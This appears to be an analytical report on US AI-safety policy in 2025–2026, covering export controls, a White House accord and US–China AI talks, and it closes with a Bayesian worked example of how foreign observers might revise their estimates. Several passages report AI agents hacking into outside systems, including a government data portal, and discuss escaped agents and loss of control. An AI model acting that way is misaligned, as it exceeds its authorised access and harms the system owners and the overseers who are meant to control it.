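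Hardly any of the foreign reaction concerned whether the models were dangerous. The exception was Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, who thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), which quotes her, argues in response that European defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do.

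The same article, a guest commentary, is one of the few European-minded pieces to discuss Washington's intentions. It calls the motives "harder-to-interpret" than those behind Biden's chip rules, particularly given the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and suggests the government may have wanted to stop Fable for everyone, Americans included, and used export controls to do so. It correctly predicted that access would return. The intention hardly mattered for Europe, since the Americans had shown they could switch the models off.

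### Britain between the two

British ministers were calmer in public. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, and described £1.6 billion of spending on Britain's own AI capabilities (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, had said in April that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She presented this as a way to shape a technology dominated by the United States and China, and did not accuse Washington of anything.

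British think tanks were more openly critical. RUSI saw the order and the export controls together as "securitisation", in which officials treat an issue as so urgent a threat that a small circle may decide it outside ordinary politics. It did not object to governments inspecting models. The Commission's AI Office may also demand information and run evaluations, but under powers published in the EU's AI Act. The American threshold was classified, so outsiders could not see which capabilities triggered it. RUSI added that the letter to Anthropic showed that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", which gave companies a strong reason to volunteer.

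RUSI also expected the controls to help China. Countries that might lose an American model overnight would have more reason to build on open models that nobody could withdraw, and many of the best were Chinese. Singapore's national programme already used Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei was marketing DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America.

Chatham House called the policy "volatile" and attributed this partly to anxiety about China's access, uncertainty about what the technology could do, and distrust between the government and the companies. It argued that by shutting out foreign testing institutes and allies, Washington weakened the shared evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash set off by AI. It also noted that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one.

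Britain's privileged position looked less secure in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the AI Security Institute its new Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, though it had given access to similar American organisations. Some feared a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The report attributes the decision to the company, so it should not be counted as government policy without further evidence.

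### What Washington appeared to fear

A foreign official who wanted to revise an estimate of US concern in the summer of 2026 had to decide whether the Americans feared AI catastrophes in general, only cyberattacks, or rivals getting hold of the models.

Lutnick's stated reasons suggest that fear of rivals motivated the controls. He cited foreign military intelligence when he imposed them and diversion when he lifted them. The scope of the ban also fits, since it covered a French engineer at Anthropic but not an American criminal. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there was no statute on AI releases and export control law, which applies only to foreigners, was the quickest tool available. The partial release of 26 June is stronger evidence, because by then officials could choose who got Mythos 5 first, and they chose only Americans. Cyberattacks can spread across borders, so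 a government mainly worried about them would have had good reason to include at least the British testers or some European banks.

The government's use of the technology supports the same conclusion. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries, even while the Pentagon was in court with the company.

Fear of cyberattacks explains the order of 2 June better than rivalry with China does, since hospitals and local banks need protection from criminals at least as much as from the Chinese state. Anyone who had concluded in 2025 that Washington did not care about any catastrophic risk should therefore have raised their estimate of how much it cared.

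The order is only modest evidence of a shift in US policy, because it asks for volunteers. The letter is stronger evidence, because the administration took a leading American model off the market for the first time, accepting a public fight and lost revenue for the company. Its meaning is unclear, though, because officials had been feuding with Anthropic for months, and GPT-5.5, which the AI Frontiers commentary considers comparable to Fable, stayed on sale. At the end of June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, which suggests that more than a feud was involved.

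Neither the order nor the letter, as reported, mentions biological weapons or models that act against their makers' wishes. CAISI was still testing for some of these dangers, but the president left them out of his most prominent AI order of the year. Observers therefore had no reason to change the view they had formed in 2025 of US policy on those risks.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after a summer of reports about AI agents hacking into other companies' systems, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

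The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and "alignment", which means whether a system pursues what its makers intend. They named cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and promised controls against systems that hack in ways nobody intended. The range is almost as wide as Biden's, but the obligations differ:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
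|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers; unintended hacking by AI systems |
| What developers do | Report on training runs, security and test results | Offer early access to the strongest models | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Who judges | The government receives the reports | The NSA, using a classified test | The company's own staff, auditor and board |
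| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". It has no legal force, though the signatories accept that governments may later write its measures into law. For an outside observer, it is good evidence that the risk of AI systems escaping control had come to the president's attention, but poor evidence that he would give up anything to prevent it, since the companies carry the whole burden and agreed to do so, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in their 2024 agreements with US AISI.

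Foreign coverage of the accord varied with what readers could compare it to at home. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted it with European law in the headline. In Turkey, Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* described its four layers of control respectfully and in detail. In Malaysia, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) led with Trump's refusal to cooperate with Beijing, despite progress at his summit with Xi, and put the accord second.

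Trump still supported rapid AI development and data centre construction. He talked of a ten-member committee to oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have. CAISSI's guidance that autumn, on escaping agents and measuring uplift, covered the dangers the June order had left out, but developers remained free to ignore it.

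## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

A few days before Trump signed the accord with the six companies, he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They had made their first AI agreement of the year in Beijing in May, when they decided to reopen the government talks that lapsed after the Geneva meeting of May 2024.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes the lapse in the talks to the change of president. According to the paper, a second round was due but never reached the agenda after Trump took office. This is only part of the explanation, because Biden held no second round either in the eight months he remained in office after Geneva.

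Experts from the two countries kept meeting unofficially in the meantime. By early 2026 some prominent Chinese figures were asking for more, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At the World Economic Forum in January, Zhao Hai of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official (Track 1) talks. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Just before Trump's visit, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, listed AI safety alongside climate change as a shared challenge for the two countries.

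### The Beijing summit

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. In a short account, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, and that the two countries needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. The ministry gave no agenda or date and named no risks.

American officials gave more detail in interviews, but not in an official text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices, so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He counted the coming AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails.

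Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Concordia AI took this to mean that Beijing would discuss a wider range of safety issues than Bessent had mentioned.

Bessent and Xie were describing different problems. Bessent worried that a terrorist or criminal might obtain a finished model, while Xie recommended a brake check, which a developer performs on the model before releasing it. Xie could easily recommend this because Chinese developers already had to test and register their models, though largely for political content. The United States had no such requirement, and later that month Trump called off the first version of his order on frontier models, even though it was only voluntary.

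Bessent's version was convenient for the Americans too. Keeping powerful models away from non-state actors is hardest for companies that publish their model weights, and many of the best open models were Chinese. If a protocol ever became binding, it could restrict Alibaba or DeepSeek more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their strongest models closed. Bessent did not say this was the purpose, and a government that really feared terrorists getting frontier models would ask for the same thing.

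He said the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead", and that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". He also told Reuters that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then take these to the rest of the world. Fudan University's researchers nonetheless saw in his remarks the first public American admission that China was a peer competitor. This reading is hard to reconcile with "substantially behind" and seems to rest mostly on the phrase about two superpowers.

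The same researchers proposed chips as their own test of sincerity. During the summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May, when the researchers' analysis appeared. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing suspect tampering. Trump first said that chip controls had not come up at the summit, then said that they had.

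The researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable" test of both countries' sincerity about the AI dialogue. Chip sales are easier to count than intentions, but they show only whether Washington will share computing power and whether Beijing will depend on it. Even if both governments refuse, they could still warn each other about an escaped AI system.

### What Chinese experts expected of Washington

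Concordia AI summarised four Chinese views published between 11 and 14 May, just before or during the summit, and cautioned that none represented official policy. These views may be more hopeful than Chinese opinion in general, because Concordia works on AI safety and both governments wanted the summit to go well.

Xiao Qian, the scholar at Fu Ying's centre who had analysed the American action plan in 2025, thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was "unrealistic". She wanted the two countries to choose narrow problems where their interests clearly overlapped, and suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, AI emergency exercises, work on shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents.

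She explained her reasoning in a second article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026). It focuses on two dangers from the latest International AI Safety Report. AI was making sophisticated cyberattacks easier, and it might lower the technical barriers to misusing biology, so that small groups or individuals could do what once took an advanced state laboratory. Xiao added a third danger, which exists only between states. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and in a crisis that doubt alone could be destabilising.

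Xiao thought better of American experts than of the American government. In unofficial talks, she had seen many specialists from both countries share similar fears, whatever their politics. Washington, though, had moved towards "strategic competition", and cooperation would require "a shift in mindset" there. She assumed that the US government was not yet ready to deal with shared risks but could be persuaded, because neither country would benefit if cyberattacks became easy and people could make pathogens at home.

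Xiao argues from common interest, but the US and China had just as much interest in common in 2025, when they held no official talks. She does not explain what had changed. The obvious candidate is Anthropic's Mythos, which she does not mention. In September 2025 she had attributed American policy to a "tech right" that disliked precaution on principle, but now she identified the obstacle as the habit of seeing China only as a rival. David Sacks, her main example of the tech right in government, had left his White House post two months earlier, though she does not link his departure to her change of view.

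Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, made the most extensive proposals. He wanted to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations, and by working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thought the two countries would have to agree on red lines. He also listed deepfakes, terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents as subjects for joint work.

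To accept this, Washington would have to negotiate operational limits on its own nuclear forces. That is a lot to expect, and Sun had doubted in January 2025 that the US government was willing to cooperate. He may not have expected it to agree. Scholars often propose what they would like to see, and he may have considered the summit a good time to do so.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, was the most guarded. She said that the harder each country sought security through technological advantage, the less secure both might become. Her conditions for cooperation were that it be reciprocal, limited to high-risk problems, and open to developing countries. On reciprocity, she said China would exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and techniques for detecting deepfakes, but would not accept "being folded passively into" systems of risk assessment or compliance "defined unilaterally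 by the US".

Cai therefore assumed that the Americans would join the talks and try to set the rules there. Bessent's remark during the same visit about spreading American values through AI models suggests she was right. Cai also warned against using AI security as a pretext for restricting civilian AI, cloud services and scientific exchange. A month later, Washington did something close to this with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

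An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a long-established foreign-policy think tank, gave the darkest account of the risks. Its contributors warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and they cited Mythos as a sign of how fast capabilities were growing. They argued that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards an effective system of governance, but left open whether Washington was willing to do so.

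In Concordia AI's summaries, none of the four accuses American officials of being indifferent to catastrophe. Their doubts are about rivalry and who writes the rules, as Chinese doubts were at the time of the Paris summit. In 2026, however, the four discussed the gravest risks by name and, with reservations, treated the US government as a counterpart for discussing them.

### The September agreements

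Bessent had said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks. They started about four months later, as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cited China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two governments had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, in the United States. This must have meant the first under that mechanism, since the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart in the trade talks, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, chaired the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported Bessent's assessment on 21 September.

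Xi arrived in Washington two days later for a state visit. When it ended, both governments announced that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has three sentences of substance. The American account differed mainly in the dialogue's name. China called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", and the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

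The American name was only Trump's preferred word for AI of any kind, though a foreign reader could take it as a sign that Washington had begun to worry about machines far cleverer than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing did not confirm this. Its Foreign Ministry said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", as quoted at length in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to call the technology artificial intelligence. The episode was trivial, but it gave outsiders a reason to be cautious whenever an American official reported that Xi had agreed to something.

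The channel was the more substantial of the two agreements. It addressed the danger that Xiao had described in May, which incidents over the summer had made easy to picture. OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not an attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview of the November meeting published in the Straits Times, reports that he considered a hotline "a step in the right direction".

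Neither government explained how the channel would work. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each country would tell the other. In comments to AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash, and who would be "at each end".

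Bessent described a broader range of possible subjects than he had in May. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he still wanted to stop cyber and biological weapons capabilities from reaching non-state actors, but now also mentioned protocols for dealing with autonomous agents that nobody could control. The addition came soon after the summer's incidents. It is some evidence that the administration wanted more from the AI talks than to make a trade deal look better, since that would not have required a larger agenda. However, Bessent was only describing what future discussions might cover.

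China's official position had changed less. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a more detailed but unofficial Chinese agenda. It cited people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiation, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (Yuyuan Tantian, 玉渊谭天), describes three. According to the article, the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a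 country fails to report. Finally, China should take a full part in the discussion, and more countries should have a voice.

This is much closer to a working arrangement than anything in the two governments' statements. Without agreed definitions, an American official might classify an escaped agent as an ordinary software fault while his Chinese counterpart treated it as an emergency. The demand for consequences shows that somebody in Beijing had noticed how easily reports through such a channel could stop. Yuyuan Tantian also reported California state senator Jerry McNerney's view that the federal government might move slowly and that his state could go first.

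Trump said at the time of the September summit that he did not want to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Xie Feng spoke at the same dinner and called the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. Bessent had now moved some way towards Xie's brake check, at least in words.

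Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again, this time to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. By the Fudan researchers' test, Washington was becoming less sincere just before the meeting.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

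The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both this line and Bessent's. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

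The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence than the Lima statement, because both governments put that 2024 commitment in writing. It is also unclear what the understanding would require. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could satisfy it by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An army that lets software pick hundreds of targets a day could comply under the first reading but would have to change its methods under the second.

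At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence might be "too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that this was new from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. It added that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, and that Trump was under pressure at home from a run of technology outages and from voters who had turned against data centres in the midterm elections.

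The promise is less of a reversal than it looks. In Shenzhen that same week, Trump had told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a technology he considered almost entirely good. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, contrasted this with Xi's call for coordination. But a private arrangement with Xi doesn't require Trump to accept rules from the UN. His government had voted against the UN's panel in February because it rejected such rules. The arrangement would, however, be the kind of closed club that Cai had said global governance must not become.

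### What had changed hands

After the leaders' meeting the officials still had their own session to hold. United Daily News reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November, again within the trade mechanism. Three days before that date, the arrangements stood as follows:

| Step | Position on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks between officials | One session in September, during trade consultations; the next due on 27 November |
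| Incident channel | Agreed in September; definitions and procedure not public |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent for the coming talks |
| Human control of military decisions | Described by Bessent; in no joint text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump without content |

Some press reports made the channel sound further along than it was. Etnet reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the mechanism already existed, while Reuters reported from the same speech that the two countries had agreed to establish it. Veja wrote on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that its details were not yet settled. By then, neither government had announced that it had reported an incident to the other or shared a method of testing models.

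The United States had only met with China and agreed to meet again. That requires little of a government, and this one had other reasons to do it. The September package included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two countries extended their trade truce to January 2027. The officials in charge of the AI talks also negotiated tariffs. Bessent wanted Chinese purchases and calmer markets, He Lifeng wanted lower tariffs, and each could offer the other a dialogue on AI without giving anything up. They would probably have agreed to it even if neither had been worried about AI.

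The trade connection may also help the AI talks last longer than the Geneva talks, which stood on their own and were easy to drop. Both countries need the trade negotiation. The consultations were the one channel the two governments used regularly, and their chairmen could get decisions from their presidents. However, the AI talks will also be the first thing at risk if the truce collapses.

If Washington was willing to talk because it believed it was ahead, as Bessent said, its willingness does not show what it would do if safety threatened that lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly told AFP that Trump's confidence gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions, and added that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

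An incident report would be better evidence. To warn Beijing that an American company's agents had escaped, Washington would have to reveal a failure by one of its most valuable companies, and perhaps a weakness in its own networks, to the government it least wants to know about them. It would do that only if it feared the consequences of silence more. Even then, it might fear a mistaken war with China rather than AI catastrophe in general, though the two fears overlap.

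Shared testing methods are harder to judge because much depends on which methods are shared. CAISSI's guidance on evaluating models is already public, so giving it to Chinese officials would prove nothing. The NSA's test of how well models can hack is classified, and so, presumably, is much of what American agencies know about models and biological weapons. Some of that knowledge would help an attacker. Either country would take a real risk by sharing even an outline of such tests for the sake of a common standard.

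In an opinion piece for the Chinese financial outlet Caixin (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed a harder subject for the next round of talks, the steps developers must take before they release a system. The two governments could discuss it, but Washington could hardly promise Beijing requirements that it had not imposed on its own developers. So far, it had left them free to refuse even a government preview of their models.

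## How far the evidence should have moved an outside estimate

By late 2026, a foreign official trying to judge how much the US government feared an AI catastrophe had almost two years of its conduct to go on. Much of that conduct was ambiguous, because a government that feared a catastrophe and one that did not could each have had reasons to act the same way. Ambiguous evidence can still justify a change of mind, and the size of the change depends on what the official thought beforehand and how much more likely one kind of government was than the other to act that way.

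### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written with odds. A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance to odds of 1 to 9. After each event the observer multiplies:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the government is concerned ÷ probability of the event if it is unconcerned)

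The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. "Concerned" here means that the US government would make real sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an official in an allied country starts at 50% and one in a rival country at 10%, and they agree on how likely each kind of government was to do each thing. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

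| Event | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Ratio | Ally's estimate afterwards | Rival's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 50% | 10% |
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% | 6% |
| Refusal to sign in Paris, February 2025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 28% | 4% |
| Renaming of the testing institute, June 2025 | same | same | 1 | 28% | 4% |
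| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 44% | 8% |

The ratios for 2025 multiply to about 0.40. This lowers the ally's odds from 1 to 0.40, a probability of 28% (0.40 ÷ 1.40), and the rival's from 0.111 to 0.044, or 4%. The June 2026 order doubles both odds, to 0.79 for the ally (44%) and 0.088 for the rival (8%).

Both officials changed their odds by the same factor in 2025, but the ally's estimate fell 22 percentage points and the rival's fell six, because the rival had little confidence to lose. Evidence of this strength moves estimates near the middle of the scale most, so an ally who had started at 90% would have fallen only to 78%. The pattern matches the public record of early 2025, when European experts were dismayed and Chinese ones mostly repeated old complaints, but the match doesn't prove that either group reasoned this way.

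The difference also affects decisions. Suppose each official would invest in a joint safety project with Washington only if his estimate were above one in three. The ally would give up on the project in 2025 and return to it in 2026. The rival would stay out throughout, and nobody watching his behaviour could tell that his estimate had halved and then doubled.

### One change of government, counted several times

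The table overstates the fall in 2025. Multiplying ratios is correct only if the events are independent once we know which kind of government is acting, and the acts of 2025 were not, because they all followed from a change of government.

A small model shows how much this can matter. A government is "repudiating" if it sets out to reject its predecessor's AI policy wholesale. Suppose a concerned government has a 0.5 chance of being repudiating and an unconcerned one a 0.9 chance, and that repudiating governments always revoke the order while others never do. Suppose also that a repudiating government refuses to sign in Paris with probability 0.75, and any other government with probability 0.25, whether or not it is concerned about catastrophe.

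Each event on its own has the probability given in the table. The probability of the Paris refusal is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 for a concerned government and 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 for an unconcerned one. But the probability of both events is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for a concerned government and 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 for an unconcerned one. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.56, the same as for the revocation alone. Once the ally has seen the revocation, he knows that the government is repudiating, so the Paris refusal gives him no further evidence about whether it is concerned.

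He should therefore stop at 36% in 2025, not 28%. The order of June 2026 would then take him to 53%, slightly above where he began, and his estimate for the rival would go from 10% to 6% and then to 11%. With the same opinions about each event, an observer can end 2026 more hopeful or less hopeful than he started, depending on whether he noticed that the events of 2025 had a common cause.

The right answer is probably between the two calculations. The refusal had some causes of its own, such as American dislike of the text's language on diversity and the UN, and a different president might have revoked the order but signed in Paris. Still, the error from simply multiplying the ratios grows with each event. The frozen reporting rules, the cancelled trips to Paris and the threatened layoffs at NIST could each have looked like further bad news. Someone who multiplied ten such events, each with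 a likelihood ratio of 0.7, would go from 50% to about 3%, even though each event mostly repeated the information that Trump had replaced Biden.

The same caution applies to good news. The order of 2 June 2026, the memorandum of 5 June and the letter to Anthropic a week later all came after the alarm over Mythos, so an observer who multiplied a favourable likelihood ratio for each would overcount in the other direction.

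### Other explanations for the American acts

Another explanation for an action weakens it as evidence by making it likelier that a concerned government would have done the same thing. Partisan repeal is such an explanation for the revocation of the AI order, which Trump cancelled in a batch of 78. If the ally thinks a concerned Republican president would have revoked it with probability 0.85 instead of 0.5, his estimate that the administration is concerned falls only from 50% to 49%.

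Partisanship explains why Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January much better than it explains what he did in the months that followed. A president who feared AI-assisted weapons but disliked his predecessor could have written his own rules against them. Trump instead issued an order about AI dominance three days after the repeal. He didn't tell officials to revise the rules on DNA screening until May, and the testing institute didn't get its new instructions on weapons risks until June.

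Industry influence explains more of the gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies and investors spread the idea that safety rules would let China win. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had funded a campaign against a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. One of its former partners, Sriram Krishnan, became a White House adviser on AI, and a former manager at Scale, Michael Kratsios, became Trump's science adviser. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to the inauguration fund.

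The article shows that opponents of regulation had access and friends in office, but not that the access changed any decision, since Trump may have appointed these people because he already agreed with them. The companies also disagreed, with Anthropic wanting tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanting looser ones. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on global catastrophic risk and influenced policy under Biden, so the publication is writing about its own opponents.

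If companies persuaded the US government to drop safety rules, that should not reassure a foreign observer, because a government they can persuade this way is unlikely to impose burdens on them.

American officials most often explained the retreat as a response to rivalry with China. Responding to DeepSeek's success, David Sacks said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, so R1 is more plausible as a justification for the revocation than as a cause of it. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, Trump called its cheap model "a very good development, not a bad development", according to a commentary by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

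That commentary, from February 2025, interpreted the revocation, a trade memorandum and the refusal in Paris as signs that Washington's policy might be shifting its focus from national security to business competition. Catastrophic risk played no part in this interpretation. The commentary suggested that the new president might be less hostile to China on AI than Biden or Congress, nearly the reverse of Sacks's explanation. Two informed interpretations of the same month's events therefore disagreed even about the direction of American policy towards China.

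Rivalry also differs from partisanship because it can coexist with great fear of AI. According to Transformer, Biden's controls on chip exports came partly from officials who worried about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and one of the people who helped shape them had researched existential risk at Oxford. A frightened government might therefore race harder, and foreigners have trouble telling whether it is acting from fear or simple ambition. Tsinghua CISS warned that if governments interpret every AI advance in zero-sum terms, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when they most need it. An observer who can explain every American act by rivalry will use likelihood ratios close to 1 and hardly ever change their mind.

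Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, calls this general problem ambiguity about the issue behind a state's behaviour. In his example, China's push into the South China Sea might be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and Americans care a good deal about some of those motives and very little about others. States also have reason to mislead, by blaming unwelcome behaviour on whichever issue matters least to the audience. An American government that was indifferent to AI catastrophe would have been happy for Europeans to believe that it refused to sign in Paris because of a few words about diversity.

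### Belief, willingness and durability

An observer may be trying to estimate what American leaders believe about catastrophic risk, what they would give up to reduce it, or whether the next government would keep making those sacrifices. The same event can be strong evidence about one of these and very weak evidence about another.

The leaders' beliefs are the hardest to estimate, partly because they disagreed. Krishnan called the idea that artificial general intelligence was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", but the White House he worked for also published a plan warning of new national security risks from frontier models in the near future. By November 2026 Trump was saying the technology might be "too super". A single estimate of Washington's beliefs would have to average the leaders' views, weighted by each person's influence, which outsiders could not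 see and which changed when Sacks left.

Fear need not lead to restraint either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents arms races as possible "trust dilemmas", in which each country would prefer that both hold back but races if it expects the other to race. The paper argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would defeat its own purpose by provoking conflict between great powers and endangering the winner's survival. A government could accept all of that and still race because it distrusted Beijing. The paper is hopeful about a treaty because countries could keep the computers that train the most advanced models apart from those that serve the military, and so let inspectors in without giving away many secrets. A government's refusal of inspection may therefore reflect a lack of trust rather than a lack of fear.

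Concern here means willingness to impose or accept burdens, and it varies with the danger and with who bears them. In 2025 the administration was ready to impose burdens on laboratories and DNA suppliers but not on AI developers, and in 2026 it did more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons or loss of control. A single probability can't represent these differences. The ally in the example would do better to keep a separate estimate of concern for each danger, and to raise only the one for cyberattacks after the June 2026 order.

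The revocation matters most as evidence of how long American AI policy lasts. Biden's order stood for less than fifteen months. Its revocation was weak evidence about what Trump feared, but it showed that a new president could end the policy on his first day. Anyone who already doubted that the United States would keep an AI policy past an election now had a clear example.

Patell and Guest (2026) call this the "type shift" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In standard models of signalling, a state has a fixed "type", a set of hidden characteristics that its actions gradually reveal. Real governments change type when new people take office or when the same people change their aims, so a signal that would be convincing from a fixed type may fail. The table above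 makes the same simplification by treating American concern as one hidden fact that did not change from 2024 to 2026, although an observer's 50% from the Biden years was partly an estimate of people who had since left office.

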